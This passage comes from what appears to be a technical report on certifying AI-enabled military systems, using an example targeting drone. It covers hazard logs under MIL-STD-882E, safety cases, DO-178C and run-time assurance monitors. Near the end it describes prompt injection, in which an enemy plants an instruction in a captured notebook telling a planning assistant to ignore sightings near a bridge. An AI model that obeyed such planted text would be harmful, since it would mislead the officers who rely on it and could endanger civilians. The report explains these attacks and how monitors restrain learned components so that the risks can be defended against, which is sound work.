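An operator who has a second source of information, such as another camera or a recent map of civilian sites, is a much stronger check than one who sees only the data the recogniser used. The operator also needs time to consult that source, and the freedom to refuse without having to justify every lost target. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Approving a list doesn't amount to assessing the reliability of intelligence that others supply, which commanders must still do, as international lawyers argue in Völkerrechtsblog.

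Hurried testing can also weaken the operator's check on the system. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then bypass it. If an army fields a weak recogniser and relies on a human to catch its errors, that person may stop looking at its proposals after a few weeks of false alarms.

The army should therefore count only the catch rate that ordinary operators have achieved in trials under the conditions for which it wants approval. When jamming cuts the link and the drone falls back to choosing its own target, that rate is zero, so the recogniser has to meet the whole requirement by itself.

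## Safety: hazards, accepted risk and the safety case

A recogniser can meet its whole requirement and still be dangerous. Suppose the army asks for a drone that attacks armoured vehicles, and the developer delivers one that finds 99 per cent of them in any weather. The drone will also attack armoured ambulances, because they are armoured vehicles, and a more reliable recogniser would find more of them. A drone can also be unreliable without being dangerous. If a faulty motor cuts out on four flights in ten, mission reliability is at most 60 per cent, but the failures hurt nobody if the warhead disarms and the drone parachutes onto empty ground each time.

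Test flights would soon expose the motor problem, but they might never expose the ambulance problem, because testers working from the requirement would score each ambulance as a hit. Safety engineers therefore have to ask what harm the drone could do while working exactly as designed, and they have a standard procedure for this.

### Military Standard 882E, step by step

The American procedure is in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as Military Standard 882E. The Pentagon amended it in September 2023 to cover civilian harm, according to *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a briefing by two Pentagon engineering officials. By October 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but a new edition, 882F, still needed approval and doesn't seem to have been published since. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023),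 lists the amended 882E as the latest edition, and a US Air Force (2026) safety supplement dated 1 May still cites it.

The first substantive task is to identify hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap. The standard defines a mishap as an event causing unintentional death, injury, damage or environmental harm. Engineers examine the hardware, the software, the people who use them, the places where they will be used, and accidents with similar systems. They enter each hazard in a log that the company and the government can read. One entry for the example drone would be "recogniser labels a civilian vehicle as armour, and the drone attacks it".

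Next they rate the severity of the mishap. It is catastrophic if it kills anyone or causes a loss of $10 million or more. The category has no upper limit, so killing a farmer on a tractor gets the same rating as killing 40 passengers on a bus. Then they rate the probability, and a matrix combines the two ratings into a level of risk. The figures in the left-hand column come from an optional appendix.

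| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

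The result depends heavily on what the programme chooses to count. Suppose tests suggest that the drone attacks one in 10,000 of the civilian vehicles it passes. If the programme counts per vehicle, the mishap is "remote" and the risk is "serious". But a drone that passes 20 civilian vehicles on a typical flight makes a wrongful attack about once in 500 flights, so counting per flight makes the mishap "occasional" and the risk "high". The standard requires the programme to write down its definition of probability, so a reviewer can at least see what it chose to count.

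The "remote" band is also wide. For an army that flies 50,000 missions a year, it runs from almost 50 wrongful attacks a year to one every 20 years, and every rate in that range counts as a serious risk.

Engineers then try to reduce the risk. The standard ranks the possible measures by effectiveness, and for the drone they might look like this:

1. Remove the hazard by design, for example by leaving out the warhead and using the drone only to observe.
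2. Change the design to make the mishap rarer or less severe, perhaps with a smaller warhead.
3. Add a protective device, such as a laser that measures each target and blocks the attack if its size doesn't fit an armoured vehicle.
4. Add a warning that alerts the operator when the ground looks unlike the training images.
5. Rely on training and written procedures, such as a ban on flights over snow.

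For catastrophic and critical hazards, the standard advises against relying on training and procedures alone. A line in the manual forbidding flights over snow would therefore be a weak solution to the tractor problem, although it is the cheapest and the easiest to add late.

After the programme checks that the measures work, an official must accept the remaining risk before the drone exposes anyone to a known hazard, including people at a test. The US Department of Defense's acquisition rules determine which official. Traditionally, the service's acquisition chief accepts high risks, a programme executive officer accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. Some of these titles are changing, and DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows that the Pentagon revised the relevant instruction in April 2026. For serious and high risks, a user representative must also formally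 agree.

Acceptance covers a recorded configuration of the system and the risk as people understood it at the time. If the brigade's reports show that the drone attacks tractors more often than expected, the programme has to rate the risk again and get a new acceptance.

The procedure makes a named person responsible for each risk, which is probably its greatest strength. But nobody can accept a risk that isn't in the log. For example, if no engineer thought of snow as a hazard for a drone, the official who signs for the drone won't know about that risk.

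### How the standard grades software

Engineers can estimate how often a bolt will break from records of other bolts, but they rarely have such records for new software. The standard therefore starts with how much control the software has over something dangerous. It combines this with the severity of the possible mishap to set a criticality level, which determines how thoroughly engineers must check the software. The table shows the levels for a catastrophic mishap.

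| Degree of control | What the software does | Level | Minimum checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no chance for a person or device to intervene in time | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or tells an operator to act at once | 1 | The same |
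| Redundant fault-tolerant | Gives commands that a person or device must complete, with independent backups | 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| Influential | Gives information that people use, but no mishap follows if they ignore it | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| No safety impact | Has no control over anything dangerous and supplies no safety information | 5 | None |

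Software generally needs less checking if the mishaps it could cause are less severe. Autonomous software that could cause only a marginal mishap is at level 3. Level 4 covers several of the milder combinations of autonomy and severity, and requires only safety tests.

The example drone's recogniser is at level 1 because it picks the target and a mistake can kill someone. An abort button might change its category from autonomous to semi-autonomous, but it would stay at level 1. An operator who needs 16 seconds to stop a 15-second dive can't intervene in time.

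In the version where the operator taps the target, the developer could argue for level 2, which doesn't require analysis of the code. That argument depends on the backups being independent, which is doubtful for an operator who sees only the picture that misled the recogniser.

If a programme leaves level 1 work undone, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk.

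### Where a learned model resists the method

Level 1 requires engineers to analyse the code, which is easy for the recogniser but nearly useless. The programs that trained the model and now run it are ordinary, readable software, but the mistake about the tractor is in the model's parameters, which a reviewer can't read the way they read code.

Britain's rules describe the same difficulty in terms of requirements. Engineers normally trace each requirement for the whole system to a software requirement, then to a detailed description of how the software will meet it, and then to the code. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) warns that with machine learning this trail often breaks at the detailed description, because developers train the model instead of writing that description.

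A careful programme would record the unread parameters as a gap and ask a senior official to accept a high risk. After reading the same files, a less careful programme could report that it had analysed all the code and treat the task as complete. The official therefore needs to know what the analysis covered.

An appendix to the US Department of Defense standard offers another way to rate software risk, by counting the independent safeguards, or interlocks, that remain when a software defect occurs. The risk is high if no interlock or human action remains to stop the defect from causing a catastrophic or critical mishap, serious if one does, medium if there are two and low if there are three.

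This approach suits learned models better, because an interlock can work whatever goes wrong inside the model. But the appendix is written for defects in the design or the code, and a recogniser that mistakes a snowy tractor for armour may have neither. Counting interlocks can also make a system seem safer than it is. Of the drone's boundary check, 40-minute timer and laser, only the laser can help protect a tractor that is inside the boundary at minute 12, so the drone has one interlock for that hazard rather than three.

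Official help has been slow to arrive. Green, giving a personal view at a 2023 conference, noted that 882E had no guidance on AI or machine learning. A year later, army aviation specialists were adapting risk assessment to AI software themselves. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) describes policies as "lacking detailed guidance".

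### The assurance case

A hazard log records which risks people found and who accepted them, but not the reasons to believe the risk ratings. An assurance case is meant to provide those reasons. It starts with a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and attaches evidence to each. When the main claim is about safety, engineers call the assurance case a safety case.

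Suppose the army wants to show that, over an approved stretch of snow-free farmland, the drone wrongly attacks a civilian vehicle no more than once in 1,000 flights. Showing this by flying alone would take 2,995 flights without a wrongful attack. The army argues instead that the drone passes two civilian vehicles per flight, that the recogniser mistakes one in 100 of them for armour, and that the laser stops 19 in 20 of those mistakes. Multiplying 2 by 1/100 and 1/20 gives one wrongful attack per 1,000 flights.

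| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone passes no more than two civilian vehicles per flight on average | Traffic counts from surveillance film | Harvest begins, or families flee the fighting by road |
| The recogniser mistakes no more than one in 100 of them for armour | Independent test data and range flights | Local farm machinery differs from the machinery in the tests |
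| The laser stops at least 19 in 20 of those mistakes | Flights past vehicles that the recogniser gets wrong | A tractor with a long trailer measures about the same as a tank |
| The drone attacks only in the approved area and conditions | Tests of the boundary, the timer and a snow detector | Jamming gives the drone a false position |

Engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. If refugees raise traffic to 20 vehicles per flight, the drone makes a wrongful attack about once in 100 flights, even though the recogniser and the laser work as well as before.

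The laser claim is the hardest to support. It concerns only the vehicles that the recogniser misidentifies, and those may be the ones shaped like tanks, so testing the laser on ordinary tractors could overstate how well it works. By the zero-failure formula, testers need 59 misidentified vehicles, and the laser must stop the attack on every one. If the recogniser makes one mistake per 100 vehicles, they would have to fly past about 5,900 vehicles to find 59. They will probably stage the mistakes instead, and someone will then have to argue that staged mistakes resemble real ones.

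The army can answer a defeater by providing more evidence or narrowing the claim, for instance to exclude harvest time. If neither works, the doubt should stay in the safety case as a risk for the accepting official to consider. This is more useful than a single reliability figure because it lets the official see which fact the figure depends on.

### AMLAS: a case for the learned part

The claim about the recogniser needs its own argument. The best-known template is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. Each of its six stages produces evidence and provides an argument pattern for developers to fill in.

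1. Scope: take the safety requirements that the wider system places on the learned component. For the drone, these would include the limit of one mistake in 100.
2. Requirements: turn them into requirements that a model can meet, covering both performance and robustness, such as a maximum error rate at every range and light level.
3. Data: specify the data, collect them, and show that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
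4. Learning: train the model, record the choices made and test it internally.
5. Verification: test it on data that the developers have not used.
6. Deployment: put the model into the system, check that it still meets its requirements there, and plan for its errors.

This gives reviewers something to examine when they can't interpret the parameters. They can ask why the developer chose 40,000 images of farmland, who labelled them, and how many show vehicles half hidden by hedges. Under AMLAS, reviewers trace requirements to data and data to test results, because they can't trace requirements to code.

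This evidence is weaker than a line-by-line trace, since good data can still produce a model that behaves in unexpected ways. It also depends on work done before stage 1, because AMLAS takes the hazards and the description of the operating environment from the wider safety process. Data counts as "complete" if it covers that description. If the description leaves out snow, a developer could finish all six stages without a single winter image. AMLAS was designed for models that are trained on labelled examples and then frozen, so it suits the drone's recogniser better than software that keeps learning in use.

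### The British rules

British defence projects have used safety cases for decades. The governing text is Defence Standard 00-056, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). A safety case, as the 2007 edition defines it, must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given environment. A safety case report summarises the argument and the progress of the safety work.

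According to UK Ministry of Defence guidance, the safety case must show that every identified risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". The second condition goes further than a risk matrix because it can require a project to reduce a risk that is already tolerable. For example, if a cheap laser would halve wrongful attacks, the project should fit it unless the cost or effort is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Under the American standard, projects should also reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level, but "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". According to older ministry guidance, only the ministry can decide what risk is tolerable and balance it against military benefit, so a contractor can't make that decision in its own safety case.

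Rules specific to AI came in November 2024 with Joint Service Publication 936, the dependable-AI policy mentioned above. It covers office software as well as weapons, and it separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. Several of the compulsory items bear directly on the example drone. The UK Ministry of Defence requires:

- a hazard analysis of the AI, with any new hazard passed up to the engineers responsible for the whole system (the policy recommends, but does not require, that the analysis cover ways in which the data could fail);
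- proof that the training method and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement;
- a demonstration that the AI behaves safely when it meets conditions outside its approved operating envelope;
- monitoring in service to check that the system is still inside that envelope.

The third item is the best protection against the snow problem in any of these documents. The developer has to show what the drone does when the ground looks like nothing in its training images, without having to predict snow specifically. A drone that attacked the nearest tractor in those conditions would clearly fail. Testers still have to choose which unfamiliar conditions to try, and the policy states that identifying all of them is not feasible.

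The British policy also defines "assurance risk", the risk that comes from the process of checking learned software, for example because requirements are vague or the software is too complex to trace. In some applications this risk will be too great, and "AI must not be adopted". For AI components with a major risk or worse, the reasons for choosing AI over existing technology should be recorded. Military Standard 882E has no equivalent, and under the American procedure a sufficiently senior official may accept a high risk that comes from software nobody could check.

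British projects with more of what the policy calls ethical risk, which includes physical harm, need more senior approval. The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or by exception a minister, approves projects with severe or critical risk. Defence-wide committees handle major risk, and individual organisations such as the army handle the rest. But teams rate the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A team that trusts its laser too much could therefore rate the drone as moderate risk and keep the decision within its own organisation, although the policy gives special attention to AI in weapons.

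Outsiders can't easily judge how much of this happens in practice. The cover note describes the policy as "the aiming point or ideal end state", and projects that can't comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the added risk. UK Defence Journal reported that each major defence organisation has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. The second part of the policy, which contains the tools for rating ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a project with the ministry's research laboratory.

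### An American framework built on claims

Some American officials want the Pentagon to use the same kind of argument. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's central AI office, propose one assurance case for each AI system. Each case's top-level claim is that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life.

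This claim is broader than a British safety case because it covers both whether the system is safe and whether it works. The framework also counts damage to the mission as a harm. The drone with the faulty motor would have a good safety case but would not satisfy this claim.

The work falls into three phases. In the first, developers describe the system, define the claims and decide what evidence each one needs and who will review it. In the second, they test, fix and test again until the reviewers accept the case. The third lasts as long as the system is in use and includes monitoring, control of software versions and reassessment after major changes.

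The strongest argument for a single case is that separate offices can each approve a system and still miss a fault that neither checks for. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither asks whether an altered image could make the robot move dangerously. A single case would cover that question, and it could also save developers from writing several versions of the same report.

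The framework is less specific than the British policy. It sets no acceptable level of risk or performance, prescribes no roles, and has no rule for when to reject AI. Developers set the criteria that others will use to express confidence in the system. The paper acknowledges that programmes will need more detail before they can apply the framework. Flexibility makes sense for a department that buys both payroll tools and missiles, but an armed drone needs limits set by someone other than its developer.

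Its definition of success is also a weakness. A system counts as "assured" once the relevant people have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case, even if their confidence comes from how well the case is written rather than from good evidence.

### Cases written to persuade

The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved, so they start from the conclusion that it is safe and look for support. They include test results that fit, but may put a poor result from a single test in the rain in an appendix or leave it out. A long, well-organised document can then give officials more confidence than a bare list of the same results would.

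In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that the Nimrod's recent safety case had missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft, and that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. The contractor had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified.

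The usual reply is independent challenge, in which someone with no stake in approval examines the safety case and looks for flaws. British projects can appoint an independent safety auditor to do this. Since the Nimrod inquiry, the UK Ministry of Defence has created the Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety across defence and investigates accidents. The ministry also names "duty holders", individuals with particular responsibility for operating a system safely, according to its guidance.

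A safety case needs independent challenge, but appointing an independent adviser does not guarantee it. The Nimrod project had one, and the inquiry found that the adviser had not properly read the contractor's reports before supporting them. A reviewer who only checks that each claim has a document attached will approve a persuasive case even if it is unsound.

It is better to ask the auditor to look for defeaters and report how many remain unanswered. For the example drone, an auditor might test the claim about the laser on a dozen hired tractors with trailers. The auditor would also need the recogniser, its training data and the results the developer decided to leave out. According to guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, an auditor can demand access to other companies only if the contract allows it. The army therefore has to secure that access when it hires the developer,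 long before there is a safety case to examine.

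## Aviation standards and run-time limits

Civil aviation gives its assessors something closer to a checklist than a safety case, whose auditors have to follow an argument written for one particular system. Developers of airliner software nearly always follow DO-178C, a standard that a committee from industry and government completed in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts other methods in principle, but its *AC 20-115D* (2017), a circular on the standard, tells developers who use DO-178C to satisfy every objective for their software's level and to produce records that demonstrate they have done so.

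### How DO-178C works

Engineers begin with the worst effect that a software fault could have on the aircraft, which sets the software's level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some people on board | 69 | 18 |
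| C | Major: much smaller safety margin, perhaps minor injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: some inconvenience or extra work | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The high-level requirement for the example drone's timer is that the warhead disarms within 40 minutes of launch. Developers break this into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them, such as comparing the clock with the launch time ten times a second. They then link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links help them find requirements that haven't been implemented and code that meets no requirement, which may do something nobody asked for.

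Engineers also measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which NASA also requires for its safety-critical software. For example, code might disarm the warhead if 40 minutes have passed or the drone has left its area. A tester could produce both outcomes by changing only the clock, and could miss a fault in the boundary check. Level A requires a further test in which the drone leaves its area before the time limit, such as at 12 minutes.

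DO-178C relies on careful work and thorough checking rather than a measured failure rate, because testing can't confirm a rate as low as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) rewrote the standard as an assurance case and found that it depends fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the requirements for the whole system. If those requirements are wrong, developers can satisfy all 71 of the standard's objectives and still produce dangerous software. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software responded to false readings from a single sensor by pushing the nose down, as its designers had specified.

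### Which steps a neural network lacks

The recogniser is a neural network, the kind of learned model developers most often use for images. Several of the standard's steps cannot be applied to it.

| Step in DO-178C | The 40-minute timer | The recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Write high-level requirements | Disarm within 40 minutes of launch | Find 90 per cent of armoured vehicles |
| Refine them into low-level requirements | Instructions a programmer can follow | None that people can read; the trained model takes their place |
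| Link code to requirements | Every line has a stated purpose | Possible for the code, but not for the parameters |
| Measure code coverage | Exposes untested branches | One image can give full coverage |
| Plan the work, control versions and audit the process | Yes | Yes |

The coverage measure fails because the recogniser's code has hardly any branches. It performs the same multiplications and additions whether the picture shows a tank or an empty field. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite a test in which one randomly chosen input exercised all of a network's code. A contractor could therefore truthfully report 100 per cent coverage after testing a single image.

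Some critics attribute the mismatch to non-determinism instead. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the output of such systems as non-deterministic by design, which would make tests unrepeatable. This description fits a frozen recogniser poorly, because it normally gives the same output for the same input.

Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to certify a neural network at level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply. Developers can treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, write ordinary code from it, and test the result against the high-level requirements. This works because regulators want less evidence when a failure would be minor, so it would not help certify a drone that could kill someone.

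### A standard still in draft

SAE International, an American-based standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write the missing rules. Their standard, to be called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is not yet available for use. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

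The draft adds a layer between the requirements for the whole system and the code. Developers specify what the learned part must do, manage its data, train it and verify it. They then install it on the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as well, which matters for a recogniser that has to fit a small processor.

Its first edition covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change after training. It applies only up to level C, which excludes any function that a safety assessment puts at level A or B. It also leaves out information security and human factors. The drone's recogniser uses an eligible technique, but its worst error would kill someone, and the standard doesn't cover enemy interference or the operator. The committee plans a separate study of reinforcement learning for June 2027.

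Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the US FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the model they deliver. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in input, and behaviour outside the approved conditions, and then show that the deployed system meets them. An army should probably also put more emphasis on the delivered model, since a contractor can document its training process impeccably and still deliver a recogniser that fails in snow.

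The FAA approves learned software case by case. Its best-known agreement concerns a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it as a level D trial because the pilot can ignore the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present it as proof that existing processes can certify a neural network. It is decent proof for advisory software, but provides little evidence about software that acts alone.

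### Europe's rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has preferred to write general rules first. EASA (2026) sorts AI by its relationship with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act under human oversight, and level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention at the time. (These levels are separate from the A to E of DO-178C.)

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, but the agency had not published its responses by September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation, was also still to come. The specifications had therefore not become law. A draft guidance paper from June 2026 goes further, exploring level 3 systems and reinforcement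 learning.

EASA has also said it will initially reject learned components at software levels A and B. The early candidates for approval are modest. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to approve runway-overrun warnings first and traffic detection next.

These rules don't bind armed forces, because EASA does not regulate military aircraft and the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. An army could adopt them, but the example drone would be at level 3, which the first proposal doesn't cover. Even the strictest civil regulators have so far offered no approved way to certify a learned component whose failure could be catastrophic.

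### Military airworthiness

American military aircraft have their own airworthiness criteria, listed in the Pentagon's 2014 handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. The criteria cover structures, engines, flight controls, software and much else, and each has a standard and a way of showing compliance. Airworthiness here means that a particular configuration can safely take off, fly and land within approved limits. Each programme selects the criteria that apply to its aircraft and agrees them with an airworthiness authority. If the aircraft does not meet a criterion, officials assess the risk and someone has to accept it, as under Military Standard 882E.

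For an uncrewed aircraft, the programme drops criteria for equipment such as ejection seats. It puts more emphasis on lost radio links and on people on the ground, who could still be hit if an engine fails and the aircraft falls.

The air force is now taking uncrewed fighters, meant to accompany crewed ones, through this process. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. Prototypes don't have to satisfy every criterion before they fly. The authority can release one configuration for tests within narrow limits, then widen the limits as results come in. In February 2026 the air force announced that it was fitting the two aircraft with mission software from Collins and Shield AI. The software connects through a common interface that separates it from the aircraft's own systems.

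Separating the flight software from the mission software makes certification more manageable. Engineers can hold the flight software to strict criteria and have it reject any mission software command that would overstress the aircraft. Outsiders can't easily judge how far the air force relies on this, because it doesn't normally publish the criteria it agrees for a particular aircraft. An airworthiness certificate covers whether the aircraft can carry and release a weapon safely, but not whether its software can correctly identify a target, such as a tank.

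### How run-time assurance works

Letting simple software overrule complicated software is the idea behind run-time assurance. It has four parts:

- The learned controller flies the aircraft in normal conditions. Nobody needs to prove that it always behaves well.
- The monitor is a small hand-written program that tracks the aircraft's position, speed and heading.
- The switching rule determines when the aircraft must stop obeying the learned controller.
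- The backup is a simple manoeuvre, such as a level turn, that engineers have checked thoroughly.

The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the aircraft within its limits. Several times a second, the monitor calculates where the aircraft would go if the backup took over now. It switches if waiting for the next check could leave the backup too little room to prevent a violation.

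American F-16s have used a similar system since 2014 to stop pilots from flying into the ground. It compares the jet's predicted path with a terrain map, and at the last moment rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The air force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers put "do no harm" and "do not impede" ahead of avoiding the ground, because pilots tend to switch off equipment that interferes with them.

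### Keeping the drone inside its area

Suppose the example drone flies level at 40 metres a second, straight towards the edge of its marked area. The backup is a turn with the wings banked at 45 degrees. The radius of the turn is

r = v² / (g tan φ)

where v is the speed, g is gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and φ is the bank angle. That gives 1,600 / 9.81, or 163 metres. The drone also needs 1.5 seconds to detect the problem and roll into the turn, and its position may be wrong by 15 metres.

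| Room needed | Calm air | Wind of 10 m/s towards the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the turn | 60 m | 75 m |
| Turn | 163 m | 232 m |
| Position error | 15 m | 15 m |
| Total | 238 m | 322 m |

The wind adds more than 80 metres because it pushes the drone outwards throughout the manoeuvre. If the monitor assumed calm air, the drone would cross the line on a windy day even if every component worked.

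The simplest switching rule would turn the drone back whenever it came within 322 metres of any edge. In a square area two kilometres across, that would leave only 46 per cent of the ground for normal flight. A better monitor takes heading into account, since a drone flying parallel to the boundary in the same wind needs only about 35 metres to turn away safely. But this monitor has more code to check, and engineers who keep adding such refinements can end up with one nearly as hard to certify as the controller.

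Within its assumptions, this protection is much stronger than a test record. Engineers can prove that the turn stays inside the line for every wind up to 10 metres a second. Because the proof doesn't depend on the learned controller, it holds even if the developer retrains the controller or an enemy has planted a backdoor in it. But the proof assumes that the monitor knows where the drone is. If jamming shifts the measured position by 500 metres, the monitor will enforce the boundary in the wrong place, so it needs a second source of position that the enemy can't disturb in the same way.

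Limits can also conflict. A drone that turns back from the boundary may turn into the path of another drone, and a collision monitor would then command the opposite turn. Engineers have to decide which limit takes priority and check the combinations, whose number grows quickly as limits are added.

A monitor does not automatically lower the standard for the learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not reduce a learned component's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system, and the FAA gave Collins no such reduction either. This caution is reasonable while regulators have so little experience of how learned components fail.

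### The X-62A flights

The X-62A was a good aircraft for testing learned software because the air force had long used it to imitate how other aircraft fly. It already had a system that monitored for dangerous conditions and handed control back to a safety pilot using ordinary F-16 controls. Learned software first flew it in December 2022 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, as part of a DARPA programme.

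The teams started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks, and in September 2023 the aircraft fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two jets came within about 600 metres at closing speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour. Across 21 test flights, engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DARPA said in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to switch the software off during the dogfights, but it did not say which side won.

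That account seems to conflict with Josh Wallin's report that test pilots shut down the dogfighting program because of its novel manoeuvres. Both accounts can be true if the pilots stepped in on earlier flights and the engineers then changed the software.

The flights showed that a learned controller could fly a real fighter in close combat, and that engineers could change it quickly while other protections were in place. They are weak evidence of reliability. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software and none had needed intervention, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 87 per cent of such flights need none. But the software kept changing, and only some of the flights were dogfights. An uncrewed fighter will also have no safety pilot to recognise an unwise manoeuvre that breaks no numerical limit.

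### What a monitor cannot check

Boundaries and minimum altitudes suit run-time assurance because a short program can calculate whether the aircraft is about to cross them. But to enforce a limit such as "attack only tanks", the monitor would have to work out from sensor data whether the object is a tank, which is the recogniser's job. Engineers have no simple, fully checked program that can do this. If they did, the army would use it in place of the recogniser.

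The difficulty is knowing when to switch to the backup. The backup itself is simple, since the drone can hold its fire, although even that could get people killed if the drone is defending a base. A minimum altitude raises the same problem, because the drone must break it to dive on a target. The monitor has to allow the dive whenever the recogniser reports a tank, so at the most dangerous moment of the flight it depends on the component it is supposed to restrain.

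Simple checks can still rule out some targets. The laser, for example, rules out targets by size, and a monitor can block any attack inside a listed hospital compound.

The army could instead add a second learned recogniser that uses a heat-sensing camera, and attack only when both identify a tank. Suppose each mistakes one tractor in 100 for a tank. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about one tractor in 10,000. If half of the first recogniser's errors also fooled the second, both would be wrong about one in 200. Only long tests of the pair can show which figure is closer. The second recogniser may well be worth having, but engineers can only estimate its value statistically and cannot give the kind of proof they can give for the turn.

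Physical limits help most by giving the recogniser fewer chances to be wrong, for example by keeping the drone away from roads. The monitor can guarantee that the drone stays inside its boundary, but the number of civilian vehicles in there with it depends on where people drew the boundary and how recently they checked the area.

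## Language models and agents

Suppose a staff officer asks a language model to draw the drone's boundary. The model reads a week of patrol reports, searches a database of civilian sites and proposes an area, which the officer approves. The model doesn't detect targets or fire weapons, but if it misses a report that families are leaving by the valley road, the drone will pass many more civilian vehicles than its safety case allows for.

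This planning assistant is an agent because it searches the database itself as well as writing text. The army can't test the assistant the way it tests the recogniser.

### Why single-task tests fit badly

A language model accepts any text and can return any text, whereas testers of the recogniser know that it takes in pictures and should return labels. The language model's developer trains it to predict the next piece of text across a very wide range of writing, and then to follow instructions. The same model can therefore summarise a report, translate an intercepted message and plan a supply route.

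Suppose the brigade uses its assistant for 20 kinds of task. By the zero-failure formula, showing 99 per cent reliability requires 299 correct answers in a row for each task, or 5,980 in total. Soldiers will probably also find an untested use for the assistant within a week, and good performance on one task, such as writing summaries, is weak evidence that it can do another, such as planning a supply route.

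The inputs are just as hard to specify. The drone's operating envelope can list terrain and weather, but an officer can word a request in thousands of ways, and the attached reports may contradict each other. Some of the text may also come from the enemy, who could hide instructions in it for the model to follow, an attack called prompt injection. A captured notebook might contain an instruction to ignore sightings near a certain bridge, and the assistant might follow it. Checking the document's format would not catch this.

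A language model's answers can also vary between runs, because it usually picks each piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates. A frozen recogniser normally gives the same output for the same picture. If the assistant correctly reports a minefield in seven runs out of ten, a tester who asks once has a 70 per cent chance of recording that it reports the minefield correctly. Turning the randomness down helps, but *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated runs can still differ under settings that users expect to give identical answers.

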